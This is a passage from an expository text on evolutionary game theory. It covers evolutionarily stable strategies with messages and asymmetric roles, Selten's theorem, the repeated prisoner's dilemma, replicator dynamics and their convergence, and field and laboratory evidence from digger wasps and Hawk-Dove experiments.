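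Refinements based on mistakes exclude almost nothing in this game. Strict perfection, which requires robustness to every pattern of rare mistakes, is among the most demanding of them, and a strictly perfect equilibrium is strategically stable by itself. Banerjee and Weibull show that, with enough messages, there are strictly perfect equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any value from 2/3 to 2. They place the messages on a ring. Senders of nearby messages play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, which earns 2/3, and senders of more distant messages play Good. Changing the number of neighbours that count as nearby changes the average payoff. Neutral stability excludes these equilibria because mutants could play Good whenever they meet with neighbouring messages. Since residents mix in those meetings, the mutants would earn as much against them as residents do, and would earn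 2 with each other.

Communication can also destabilise a mixed ESS. In a game where two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one, playing each action half the time is an ESS without messages and earns ½. Suppose players can first send one of two messages, and mutants send each half the time. When two mutants send different messages, they use the difference to decide who takes which action, so both earn 1. When their messages match, they randomise as the residents do and earn ½. Mutants therefore earn ¾ on average against each other and ½ against residents, while residents earn ½ against everyone. The mixture is no longer even neutrally stable, although the messages have no meaning of their own and sending them does not directly affect payoffs.

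Banerjee and Weibull regard neutral stability as suitable for the medium run, because drift among strategies that earn the same payoff can be very slow. Evolutionary stability accounts for the long-run effects of drift and therefore rejects equilibria with unused messages.

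## What happens when players have different roles or move in stages

In the coordination game with messages, mutants destabilized a mixed ESS by using the messages to settle who took which action. In many contests, the players already differ in a way that can settle this without communication. For example, one animal owns a territory and the other has just arrived, or one parent is male and the other female. The definition of an ESS covers only symmetric games, so we first have to turn such a contest into a symmetric game.

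### Turning roles into strategies

Geritz lets chance assign the roles and lets a strategy specify what a player does in each. Suppose the player in role 1 plays p and the player in role 2 plays q. Call their payoffs u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q). A strategy is then a pair x = (p, q). If both players are equally likely to get either role, a player with the strategy y = (s, t) earns

u(y, x) = ½u₁(s, q) + ½u₂(p, t)

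against an opponent who plays x. Everyone now chooses from the same list of pairs, so the game is symmetric, even if the two roles offer different actions. An individual need not experience both roles. A male never behaves as a mother, but he can pass on genes that affect how his daughters do.

### Selten's theorem

In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980, reprinted in 1988), Reinhard Selten proved that an ESS of a game whose players always have different roles must be pure. Geritz proved the slightly stronger statement that it must be a strict equilibrium.

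Let x = (p, q) be an ESS. It is an equilibrium, so q is a best response to p in role 2. Suppose that some other t does equally well there, so that u₂(p, t) = u₂(p, q). Consider the mutant y = (p, t), which differs from the residents in role 2 only. Against residents it earns exactly what they earn, so the stability condition has to decide. When they meet a mutant, the two types earn

- resident: ½u₁(p, t) + ½u₂(p, q)
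- mutant: ½u₁(p, t) + ½u₂(p, t).

These are equal, so x is not an ESS. The same argument works for role 1, so an ESS has no alternative best response in either role. It is therefore strict, and hence pure. Conversely, every strict equilibrium is an ESS.

A mixed ESS in a game without roles is stable because mutants do worse against each other than residents do against them. Here the mutant behaves differently only in role 2, where its opponent is always in role 1. Mutants and residents act alike in role 1, so mutants never face the new behaviour and selection does not act against it.

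### Hawk-Dove with ownership

Suppose two animals contest a territory that one of them already owns, and both know which one. Ownership has no effect on the payoffs. If V < C, "fight as owner, retreat as intruder" is a strict equilibrium. An owner facing a Dove earns V by fighting and V/2 by not fighting, while an intruder facing a Hawk earns 0 by retreating and (V − C)/2 by fighting, which is negative. The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is also a strict equilibrium.

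| | Stable without roles | Stable with roles |
|---|---|---|
| V > C | Hawk | Always fight |
| V = C | Hawk | Nothing |
| V < C | Hawk with probability V/C | Only owners fight, or only intruders fight |

The middle row follows from the theorem. At V = C, Hawk and Dove earn the same against a Hawk, so Hawk resists invasion only because of the stability condition. With roles, a mutant that plays Dove only as an intruder never meets an owner who plays Dove, so it earns the same as the residents against every opponent.

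Mutants who fight only as owners can invade the old mixture because they do better against each other than residents do against them. With V = 2 and C = 4, everyone earns ½ in a population that plays Hawk half the time. The mutants also earn ½ against residents, and residents earn ½ against them. But the mutants never fight each other, so they earn 1 on average when they meet. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, therefore expected mixtures only in contests without an asymmetry. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, saw a similar contrast among human players in the laboratory.

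The theorem does not select between the two ownership rules. The rule that favours owners, which biologists call "Bourgeois", is far more common in nature. For the rule that favours intruders, Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider (*Oecobius civitas*). A spider that loses its refuge runs to a neighbour's web, the neighbour runs to the next web, and one intrusion can displace many spiders.

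When roles affect who wins fights, the odd rule that the stronger animal retreats can stop being stable. Suppose the stronger animal wins a fight with probability w. The rule is stable only if the stronger animal would lose on average by fighting back, which means wV − (1 − w)C < 0, or w < C/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 4, the limit is 2/3. Above it, the only stable rule is that the weaker animal retreats.

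Finding out who is stronger may also take time or energy. Geritz compares animals that spend that time or energy to learn their role and then follow the rule with animals that ignore roles. With the same V and C, the animals that assess resist invasion by the others if assessment lowers their payoff by less than ½ per contest. The calculation assumes that each role is equally likely, which is unrealistic for strength, since a strong animal usually meets weaker ones.

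### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever pure actions the players choose, one of them gains by switching, so in the only equilibrium each shows heads with probability 1/2. This equilibrium is not strict, so by Selten's theorem the game has no ESS.

Every symmetric game with two different actions has an ESS, but a game with two roles and two actions in each role may have none. When the players' incentives to switch actions form a cycle, changing all the payoffs slightly does not create an ESS, because the cycle remains and there is still no strict equilibrium.

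### When a mixture can survive roles

Selten's proof requires that two opponents always have different roles. Each player must know its own role, but may have incomplete information about its opponent's. If two players in the same role can meet, an ESS may be mixed. For example, if two intruders sometimes arrive together at a territory and can tell that it has no owner, nothing distinguishes one from the other. An ESS can then combine "owner fights, intruder retreats" with playing Hawk with probability V/C at unowned sites. The mixture can be stable because mutants that behave differently at those sites sometimes meet each other there.

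*Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares three classes of definition for games in which players meet both their own kind and the other kind. Strict equilibria satisfy all three, but other ESSs, pure or mixed, may satisfy one definition and fail another. Whether such a game has a mixed ESS therefore depends on the definition used.

Errors about roles have a similar effect, because both players may then believe that they own the territory. Suppose that each misjudges its role with probability e, independently of the other. They hold the same belief with probability k = 2e(1 − e). In a population that plays Hawk with probability V/C regardless, take mutants who fight more often by an amount t when they believe they are owners and less often by t when they believe they are intruders. The two-action formula gives the mutants' lead over residents, when each meets a mutant,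 as −C/2 times the average product of the two players' departures from the mixture. That product is t² when the beliefs agree and −t² when they differ, so the lead is

(C/2)(1 − 2k)t² = (C/2)(1 − 2e)²t².

The mixture is still unstable unless e = ½, when beliefs carry no information. But at e = 0.4, the mutants' advantage is only 4% of what it would be with perfect recognition.

A lead this small can matter less than other influences on payoffs. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can arise without deliberate randomising. If each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, everyone can have a strictly best action while their choices still look random to others. The rule of following one's best action is then strict and therefore evolutionarily stable, which seems to contradict Selten's result. In *Evolution and mixed strategies* (2001), Binmore and Samuelson reconcile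 the two results through the invasion barrier. Rules that approximate a mixture in this way have high barriers when the private variation is relatively large and roles are hard to identify, and low barriers in the opposite case.

Errors can also produce an ESS in which animals randomize. Let V/C = ¼ and e = 0.2, so that k = 0.32. If every animal that believed itself the owner fought, it would face a Hawk 32% of the time, which is too often for fighting to be worthwhile. A stable strategy is to retreat when one believes oneself the intruder and otherwise to fight with probability 0.25/0.32, or about 78%. Because two animals that both believe they are owners can meet, mutants that fight more or less often do worse against each other than residents do against them.

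However, *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* finds that Bourgeois behaviour, which respects ownership, can be stable under a wider range of conditions if intruders sometimes believe they are owners.

When roles do not affect payoffs, they serve only as signals. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the patterns of play that ESSs produce in Selten's model are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria of the original game in which disobeying would always lower a player's payoff.

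### Situations that never arise

If intruders always retreat, no fights take place, so selection does not act on how the animals would fight. Yet Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that the rule is stable only if fighting would be damaging enough.

Unsent messages caused the same difficulty in the coordination game, and it can arise in any game with several stages. If a situation never arises between two residents, it also never arises in matches involving mutants who would act differently only there. Both types then earn the same payoff, so the resident strategy is not an ESS. An ESS must therefore lead to every situation in which a player has a choice.

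The requirement rejects reasonable equilibria along with unreasonable ones. In the earlier example, a firm considers entering a chain store's market. Suppose chance decides who is the firm and who is the store. The store earns 2 if the firm stays out, 1 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. If the firm profits from entering when the store shares, "enter, and share" is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. If the market is so small that the firm loses money even when the store shares, the firm should stay out, and the sensible plan for the store is still to share if the firm enters. That equilibrium is not an ESS, because store owners who would fight do just as well when nobody enters.

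Ganzfried removes part of the problem by treating two strategies as the same if they differ only at situations the player's own earlier choices rule out. The store's plan remains a separate strategy because the firm's choice, not the store's own, rules out its use.

### Selten's limit ESS

Selten addressed this in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983) by letting players make mistakes. A perturbed game sets a minimum probability for each action in each situation. A strategy is a limit ESS if it is the limit of ESSs of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Selten allows minimum probabilities of zero, so every ESS is a limit ESS.

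In the small market, the firm now occasionally enters by mistake. The store then earns strictly more by planning to share, and the firm earns strictly more by staying out as often as it can. These strategies form a strict equilibrium of each perturbed game, and their limit is "stay out, and share". Planning to fight is not a limit ESS. Selten's trembling-hand perfection uses mistakes to make Nash equilibrium harder to satisfy, but mistakes make evolutionary stability easier to satisfy because they break ties.

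Selten's 1983 paper contained a mistake about which conditions guarantee evolutionary stability. His 1988 sequel, which has the same main title, corrects it. The sequel splits a game into a "top" and an "abridgement" and gives sufficient conditions for a regular limit ESS.

Van Damme concluded in 1987 that every limit ESS is neutrally stable, and others repeated this as well known. Heller (2013), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, refuted the claim using a game with only one stage.

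| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is not neutrally stable. Mutants who play action 2 earn 2 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other, but against mutants they earn 3 while residents earn 1. Suppose instead that everyone must play each action with probability at least η, and that residents play action 1 as often as this permits. Action 1 then gains 3η over action 2 from accidental uses of action 3 and loses 2η from accidental uses of action 2. Action 1 is therefore strictly better than action 2 by η, so the residents' strategy is an ESS of the perturbed game, and action 1 is a limit ESS.

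The residents' advantage comes from mistakes, so it is small when mistakes are rare. If mutants play action 2 as often as permitted, the invasion barrier is η/(2 − 6η), or about 0.5% when η is 1%, and it shrinks to zero as η does. A limit ESS therefore has to resist only mutants who are rare even compared with mistakes. Heller's stricter "uniform limit ESS" requires the same barrier to hold in all the perturbed games, and he proves that it implies neutral stability. He also reports that the limit ESSs in applied work, including a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by Yong-Gwan Kim, meet this definition.

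Mutation can have the same effect as mistakes in play. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) models games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. With large populations and rare mutation, the only stable outcome is the one found by working out the best move at each point, starting from the end of the game.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector. If two players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Cressman (1996) proved in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that mutual defection is also dynamically stable. Cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is uncertain.

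If T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each round is followed by another with probability ¾, players expect four rounds. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each expect a total payoff of 12. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat expects 4 from the first round and 3 from the rest, or 7 in total. Tit-for-tat is a best response to itself here, and it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. Axelrod and others took it to be evolutionarily stable.

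Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that even tit-for-tat is not stable. When two players use the same pure strategy, they follow one fixed sequence of moves, so most of the situations the strategy covers never arise. Unconditional cooperators, for example, behave exactly like tit-for-tat players when everyone cooperates, so their share can drift upwards. A defector earns 7 against tit-for-tat but 16 against an unconditional cooperator. Once more than five ninths of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors earn more on average than the 12 that players get from cooperating with each other, and they can spread.

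A strategy that mixes after every history brings all histories about, but Selten's theorem prevents it from being an ESS. Any ESS would have to mix after every history, since otherwise some situation would never arise. Suppose that one player cooperated and the other defected in the first round, so that they now have different roles. Consider a mutant that changes its behaviour only after it has cooperated and its opponent has defected. It earns as much against residents as they do against each other, because residents mix in that situation. Two mutants can never both be in that situation, so the mutant also does as well against other mutants as residents do. Therefore no strategy, pure or mixed, is an ESS.

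Several papers developed this result in steps. *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) treats finite mixtures of pure strategies. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, show that weaker forms of stability do not give lasting protection either. If the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium admits a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe such paths from cooperation to defection and back.

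### Mistakes in the repeated game

All these arguments assume that players carry out their plans without error. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be an ESS if there is always some chance of a mistake. The strategy has to be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence occur, so a mutant that would act differently after any one of them eventually gets a lower payoff.

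Always defecting passes this test, but ordinary tit-for-tat does not. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. With the payoffs above, the other player expects about 9.1 from retaliating and 12 from overlooking the mistake. Boyd found that a modified version of tit-for-tat does pass.

The authors of the mistake-based replies disagree less about whether ESSs return than about how many there are. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) calls the negative result a possible "mathematical technicality" that depends on players who are too perfect. It requires every probability of cooperating to lie between e and 1 − e, and finds that an ESS must always choose one of these two limits. Among strategies that remember one round, it finds exactly three ESSs when e is small:

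- "Pavlov" cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round.
- "Grudge" cooperates only if both players cooperated.
- The third always defects.

Two of them, Pavlov and Grudge, also need suitable payoffs, according to a student draft, *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens, 2013). A player who defects once against Pavlov earns T, then P while both defect, and then returns to cooperation, so Pavlov needs 2R > T + P. Against Grudge, a player stuck in mutual defection can keep cooperating until the partner slips. The wait lasts about 1/e rounds, and the cooperation that follows lasts about half as long because either player may slip. The average payoff is therefore (R + 2S)/3, and Grudge needs P to be greater than this. With the payoffs above, Pavlov meets its condition but Grudge does not, because P only equals (R + 2S)/3.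 David Housman, who reviewed the draft, thought the 2002 proof was incorrect but did not identify the error.

More strategies are stable when players have longer memories. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) notes that, once players make mistakes, many strategies that are equilibria after every history can be evolutionarily stable. Without mistakes no strategy is stable, but with them both cooperation and permanent defection may be. Mistakes can also make a strategy stable in larger groups. In *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021), the strategy of cooperating only as long as everyone else does is neutrally stable without mistakes, and becomes an ESS if players make rare mistakes and the game is likely enough to continue.

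Rare mistakes also give weak protection against a mutant that differs from the residents only after a mistake, because it loses payoff only when one happens. If mistakes happen in one contest in a thousand, the mutant's average loss is about a thousandth of the payoff lost through a wrong response, and it can still spread widely by chance in a population of moderate size.

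## Whether populations reach a stable mixture

The definition of an ESS compares payoffs at one moment and does not specify how a population changes afterwards. Finding out whether a population moves towards a stable mixture requires a rule for how payoffs change the share of each action.

### The replicator dynamics

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the rule that most later work starts from. Each individual plays one action all its life, its offspring play the same action, and the payoff to an action is the rate at which the number of individuals playing it grows. Let y_i be the share of the population that plays action i. The number of individuals playing action i grows at rate u(i, y), and the whole population grows at the average rate u(y, y). A share is a ratio of these two numbers, and a ratio grows at the difference between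 their growth rates, so

dy_i/dt = y_i [u(i, y) − u(y, y)].

These are the replicator dynamics. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, and multiplying every payoff by a positive number changes only the speed of the dynamics. An action that nobody plays stays absent because individuals inherit their actions from their parents.

The same equation also describes imitation. Suppose people occasionally look at a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that person earns more, switch to that person's action with probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The net flow from action j to action i is then y_i y_j [u(i, y) − u(j, y)], and summing over all j gives the replicator dynamics. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, credits this derivation to Karl Schlag.

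In the Hawk-Dove game, let s be the share of Hawks. A Hawk earns (V − Cs)/2 more than a Dove, so

ds/dt = ½ s(1 − s)(V − Cs).

The share of Hawks rises when it is below V/C and falls when it is above. Any population that contains both types therefore approaches the stable mixture. A population of only Doves does not change, but adding a single Hawk starts it toward the mixture.

More generally, a stable resting point of the replicator dynamics is always a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a result that Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, list as part of the subject's "folk theorem". At a resting point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some absent action would earn more than the average, so its share would grow exponentially from any small starting share.

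### Why an ESS attracts nearby populations

A mixture x is asymptotically stable if populations that start close enough to x remain close to it and eventually converge to it. Taylor and Jonker proved that every regular ESS has this property. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, extended the result to every ESS with a shorter proof, and noted that Christopher Zeeman had already found an unpublished one. Their proof follows a single quantity along the population's path,

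P(y) = the product of y_i raised to the power x_i, over all actions i in the support of x.

P is highest at y = x. To see this, take logarithms:

ln P(y) − ln P(x) = Σ x_i ln(y_i/x_i).

The right-hand side is an average of logarithms, so it is at most the logarithm of the average. That average is the sum of y_i over the support of x, which is at most 1, so the right-hand side is never positive. It is zero only if every ratio y_i/x_i equals 1.

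P also rises along every path near an ESS. The growth rate of y_i is u(i, y) − u(y, y), so the growth rate of P is

Σ x_i [u(i, y) − u(y, y)] = u(x, y) − u(y, y).

This is the resident's lead against mutants, which local superiority makes positive for every other y close to x.

The result follows from these two facts. The states where P is only slightly below its maximum form a small region around x. A path inside this region cannot leave, because P would have to fall. Within this region but outside any smaller one around x, P grows at a rate above some positive number, so the path must eventually enter the smaller region too. It therefore converges to x.

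If an ESS x plays every action, the population converges to x from any starting point at which all the actions are present. Because x plays every action, every mutant does as well against x as x itself does. The stability condition therefore makes u(x, y) − u(y, y) positive for every y other than x, so P rises from any such starting point. An ESS that leaves some actions out may attract only nearby populations. In the Stag Hunt, populations with more than three quarters stag-hunters end up hunting only stag, and those with fewer end up hunting only hare.

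Convergence can be slow if the ESS is not regular. Take a game with two actions that tie against action 1, while action 1 earns b against action 2 and action 2 earns d < b against itself. Action 1 is an ESS, and the share q of action 2 changes by

dq/dt = −(b − d)q²(1 − q).

For small q the share falls roughly as 1/((b − d)t), where t is elapsed time, whereas disturbances near a regular ESS die out exponentially. Taylor and Jonker needed regularity because their method keeps only terms proportional to the disturbance, and here there is no such term.

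In rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff t, P is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Its growth rate is the resident's lead calculated earlier, which has the opposite sign to t. If t is negative, the population spirals in towards the mixture. If t is zero, P never changes and the population goes round the mixture in a closed loop. If t is positive, the population spirals outwards.

### An attractor that is not an ESS

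In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture attracts the population exactly when it is an ESS. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that this equivalence always holds in games with two actions. With three or more actions, a mixture can attract the population without being an ESS.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
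| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Action 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Against the mixture x = (3/18, 8/18, 7/18), every action earns 43/18, so x is an equilibrium. Against action 3, the mixture earns (8 × 5 + 7 × 4)/18 = 68/18, or about 3.78, but action 3 earns 4 against itself. So x is not an ESS, or even neutrally stable.

The replicator dynamics nevertheless lead the population to x. Let z = y − x be a small departure from the mixture. Taylor and Jonker's method drops all products of small quantities, which leaves

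dz_i/dt = x_i [(Az)_i − x'Az].

The departures sum to zero, so z₃ = −z₁ − z₂, and for this game the equations become

- dz₁/dt = (4/9)z₁ + (5/4)z₂
- dz₂/dt = −(40/27)z₁ − (2/3)z₂.

Solutions to a pair of equations like this converge to zero if the sum of the two diagonal coefficients is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the sum is −2/9 and the determinant is 14/9. The population spirals inwards, and each turn takes about five units of time and reduces its distance from x to 57% of what it was.

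The linear equations apply only near x, but the attraction extends to every population that contains all three actions. P does not rise along every path here, and another function takes its place:

Q(y) = y₁^(9/85) y₂^(48/85) y₃^(28/85) / S, where S = y₁/4 + y₂/2 + y₃/3.

Let f = y₁/(4S) − 9/85 and g = y₂/(2S) − 48/85. Under the replicator dynamics, the growth rate of Q is S(4f² + fg + g²), which is positive everywhere except at x, the only point where f and g are both zero. Since Q is zero whenever an action is missing, every path that starts with all three actions present converges to x.

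The difference comes from what happens to mutants who play action 3. Against them, action 3 earns 4 and the residents average 3.78, so the mutants do better than the residents as a group. But each individual plays only one action, and those playing action 2 earn 5 against action 3, so the share of action 2 grows fastest. Action 3 earns nothing against action 2 and soon loses its advantage, while action 1 earns 5 against action 2 and grows next. The population therefore spirals in toward the mixture.

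Taylor and Jonker gave the same explanation for their own example, whose payoff matrix has rows (2, 1, 5), (5, k, 0) and (1, 4, 3). For k between −8 and 8.5, one equilibrium uses all three actions. It is an ESS only if k < 0, but it attracts nearby populations whenever k < 3. If k is slightly above 3, the equilibrium is unstable and the population can settle into a permanent cycle around it.

### When individuals can randomise

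The ESS condition seems too strict for such games, but the replicator dynamics assume that every individual plays a single action. A mixture can also describe individuals who each randomise. Suppose that the population contains several types, that type j plays the mixed strategy p_j, and that offspring inherit the whole strategy. If q_j is the share of type j and y is the average strategy of the population, then

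dq_j/dt = q_j [u(p_j, y) − u(y, y)].

Ross Cressman defined a mixture x as strongly stable if, in any population whose types can be combined to average x, the average strategy returns to x from every nearby starting point. Cressman and Apaloo report that the strongly stable strategies are exactly the ESSs.

One direction follows from the earlier calculation. Suppose x is the average of the types p_j with weights w_j. The product of the q_j, each raised to the power w_j, grows at rate Σ w_j u(p_j, y) − u(y, y), which again equals u(x, y) − u(y, y). So if x is an ESS, the product rises whenever the average strategy y is near x but different from it.

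For the other direction, consider a population with only two types, residents who play x and a share ε of mutants who play y. The mutants' share changes at the rate

dε/dt = −ε(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)r + εm],

where r and m are the resident's leads against residents and against mutants. If x is not an ESS, then for some mutant this expression is zero or positive at small ε, so the mutants do not die out and the average strategy does not return to x.

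In the three-action game above, suppose every individual plays the mixture (3/18, 8/18, 7/18), and introduce a few mutants who always play action 3. Then r = 0 and m = 68/18 − 4 = −2/9, so the mutants' share grows at the rate (2/9)ε²(1 − ε) until they have replaced all the residents. The same mixture attracts a population in which each individual plays a single action, but the residents here cannot adjust their proportions. None of them plays only action 2, so no type earns the full 5 against the mutants.

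Taylor and Jonker had anticipated this distinction. They argued that a group of mutants with a higher average payoff could exploit this advantage only by keeping the group's composition fixed, which would require its more successful members to transfer some of their gains to the others. Mutants who randomise need no such transfer, because each one plays the whole mixture. The weaker condition of asymptotic stability is therefore enough when every individual is known to play a single action, but an ESS is needed when it is not known how individuals produce the mixture.

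Even then, the theorem applies only to the average strategy, since a mixed ESS does not fix which individuals play which actions.

### Populations that change in steps

The replicator dynamics are continuous, but many populations change in steps, such as yearly generations. The corresponding rule is

new y_i = y_i × [1 + h u(i, y)] / [1 + h u(y, y)],

where h is the step size. In biology, h is the inverse of background fitness, the number of offspring that an individual has regardless of the game. If the game has little effect on reproduction, h is small and the population moves almost as it would in continuous time.

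With larger steps, an ESS can be unstable. Rock-paper-scissors with a negative tie payoff t is again a convenient example. In continuous time, the population follows a curve that bends inwards around the equal mixture. A step takes it along a straight line in the direction in which the curve is heading, so it ends up outside the curve. If the step is large enough, this error exceeds the inward pull. Linearising the rule around the mixture shows that the mixture attracts nearby populations only if

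h < −2t/(1 + t²).

The right-hand side is below 1 for every t between −1 and 0, so with h = 1 the mixture is unstable throughout this range, although it is an ESS. Cressman and Apaloo state the same result for a background fitness of 1. If t = −0.1, the step has to be smaller than about 0.198 for the mixture to be stable, which means a background fitness of just over 5.

The rule is also a version of multiplicative weights, a method from machine learning that repeatedly raises the weight of options that have done well. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* contains a proof that every ESS is asymptotically stable under this rule if the step size is chosen suitably at each state. The proof uses the relative entropy of x and y, which is ln P(x) − ln P(y). One step changes it by approximately

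−h[u(x, y) − u(y, y)],

plus terms of order h². Near an ESS the first part is negative, and a small enough step keeps the rest from outweighing it. Poorly chosen steps can produce chaos even in simple games. The theorem allows the step to vary from one state to the next, and the paper leaves open whether a constant small step always suffices. Franz Weissing had stated in 1991 that it does for an ESS that plays every action, but never published a proof.

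### Other ways of changing behaviour

People may also choose an action because they can see that it pays well, even if nobody they know is using it. Sandholm studied three kinds of rule that allow this: people compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen action, compare a chosen action's payoff with the population average, or switch straight to the best action available. He proved that a regular ESS is asymptotically stable under each kind. The result for the first kind requires the mild restriction that the rate of switching to an action depends only on how much more it pays, not on which action a person is leaving.

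Sandholm's proof needs both parts of regularity. The unused actions earn strictly less than the others, so people abandon them, and because the matrix D is negative definite, the shares of the remaining actions move back towards the equilibrium. He left open whether the result holds for ESSs that are not regular, except in games with two actions, where it does.

The link is weaker for some rules based on imitation. Economists call a rule monotone if actions with higher payoffs grow faster, by whatever amount. Near an equilibrium that plays every action, a smooth monotone rule behaves like the replicator dynamics with its speed multiplied by a constant c ≥ 0, a result that Sandholm credits to Cressman. If c is positive, a regular ESS attracts nearby populations. If c is zero, the pull towards the equilibrium vanishes to first order, and what happens depends on the finer details of the rule.

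Whether a locally stable ESS also attracts distant populations can depend on the adjustment rule. In rock-paper-scissors with t between −1 and 0, the replicator dynamics lead to the equal mixture from every starting point where all three actions are present. Cressman and Apaloo report that, for the same payoffs, one can construct a monotone rule under which some populations spiral outwards and approach a permanent cycle. Evolutionary stability therefore reliably predicts the effect of small disturbances under most plausible rules, but the effect of large ones depends on the rule.

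### Digger wasps

Biologists in the field usually cannot change how common each behaviour is, but they can measure how successful it is. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins did this for the great golden digger wasp in *Evolutionarily Stable Nesting Strategy in a Digger Wasp* (1979). A female either digs a burrow for her egg or enters an existing one. Entering saves the work of digging if the burrow is abandoned, but if its owner is still using it, the two wasps may fight and only one lays an egg there. Entering should be less successful as it becomes more common, because there are then fewer abandoned burrows per wasp looking for one.

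At a site in New Hampshire, digging yielded 0.96 eggs per 100 hours and entering yielded 0.84, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual wasps did both. These results fit a mixed strategy that each individual plays, rather than a population divided into diggers and enterers. The model did not fit the data from a second site, in Michigan.

The equilibrium condition requires equal success in every mixed equilibrium, including unstable ones such as the mixture in the Stag Hunt. Testing stability would require changing how often wasps enter and checking that the behaviour made rarer then does better. The lack of a significant difference in success is also weak evidence of equality, and in the New Hampshire data entering was about an eighth less successful than digging.

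### Hawk-Dove in the laboratory

Experimenters can disturb a human population and watch whether it returns. The experiment by Oprea and colleagues compared two ways of matching the same players in the same Hawk-Dove game. Everyone could either meet all the other players or only those in another group. In the second case, the replicator dynamics apply to each group separately. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of Hawks in the two groups, then

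ds₁/dt = ½ s₁(1 − s₁)(V − Cs₂), and likewise for s₂.

When the share of Hawks in both groups is near V/C, a disturbance that raises both shares equally dies out, but a disturbance that raises one and lowers the other grows. The mixture is therefore unstable, in line with Selten's theorem, and one group should end up all Hawk and the other all Dove.

Each of the eight sessions had 12 students from the University of California, Santa Cruz, except one with 10. The students played 20 periods of two minutes and could change their action at any time. The payoffs corresponded to V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 added to each. If s is the share of Hawks among a player's opponents, a Hawk earned 15 − 15s and a Dove earned 9 − 6s, so the mixed equilibrium has two thirds Hawks. Everyone earns 5 there, compared with 15 for Hawks and 3 for Doves if one group plays only Hawk and the other only Dove.

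The computer drew each player's first action at random, so every period started with about half the players choosing Hawk. Half the sessions began with one type of matching and half with the other, and after ten periods the experimenters switched the type without telling the players. The display was the same under both types, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the players' responses to their payoffs.

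When any two players could be matched, the share of Hawks rose quickly from one half and settled close to two thirds. When players were matched only with the other group, play moved towards one group of Hawks and one of Doves, even though half the players then earned a fifth as much as the others. The order of the two treatments made no qualitative difference.

Earlier evidence was less clear. Oprea and colleagues report that in an experiment by Daniel Friedman with 10 to 16 rounds per game, single populations came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven eighths of cases, but within one player in less than a third. With two populations, play stayed within two players of the mixture in 81% of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14%. The newer experiment let players revise their choices continuously, which gave the population much more time to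 settle in each period.

These results are good evidence that the mixture is stable in one population and not in two, but they do not show that any player randomised. If 8 of the 12 players always played Hawk and the other 4 always played Dove, every player would earn less by switching. A Hawk would face 7 Hawks among 11 opponents and earn 5.45, compared with 5.18 as a Dove. A Dove would face 8 Hawks and earn 4.64, compared with 4.09 as a Hawk. Friedman had concluded that a population in which everyone played the same mixed strategy could not explain the convergence he saw. Because the game has only two actions, the experiment cannot distinguish an ESS from a mixture that only attracts the population.

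A later experiment, also in continuous time, covered the cases in between by drawing a fraction κ of each player's payoff from the other group and the rest from the player's own. Under the replicator dynamics, a difference between the groups near the mixture shrinks if κ is below one half and grows if it is above. If V/C is greater than one half, then for κ between one half and V/C, one group plays only Hawk and the other still mixes. The results largely matched these predictions, but the groups began to specialise at a higher κ than predicted, and the share of Hawks in the mixed range differed systematically from the predicted share.

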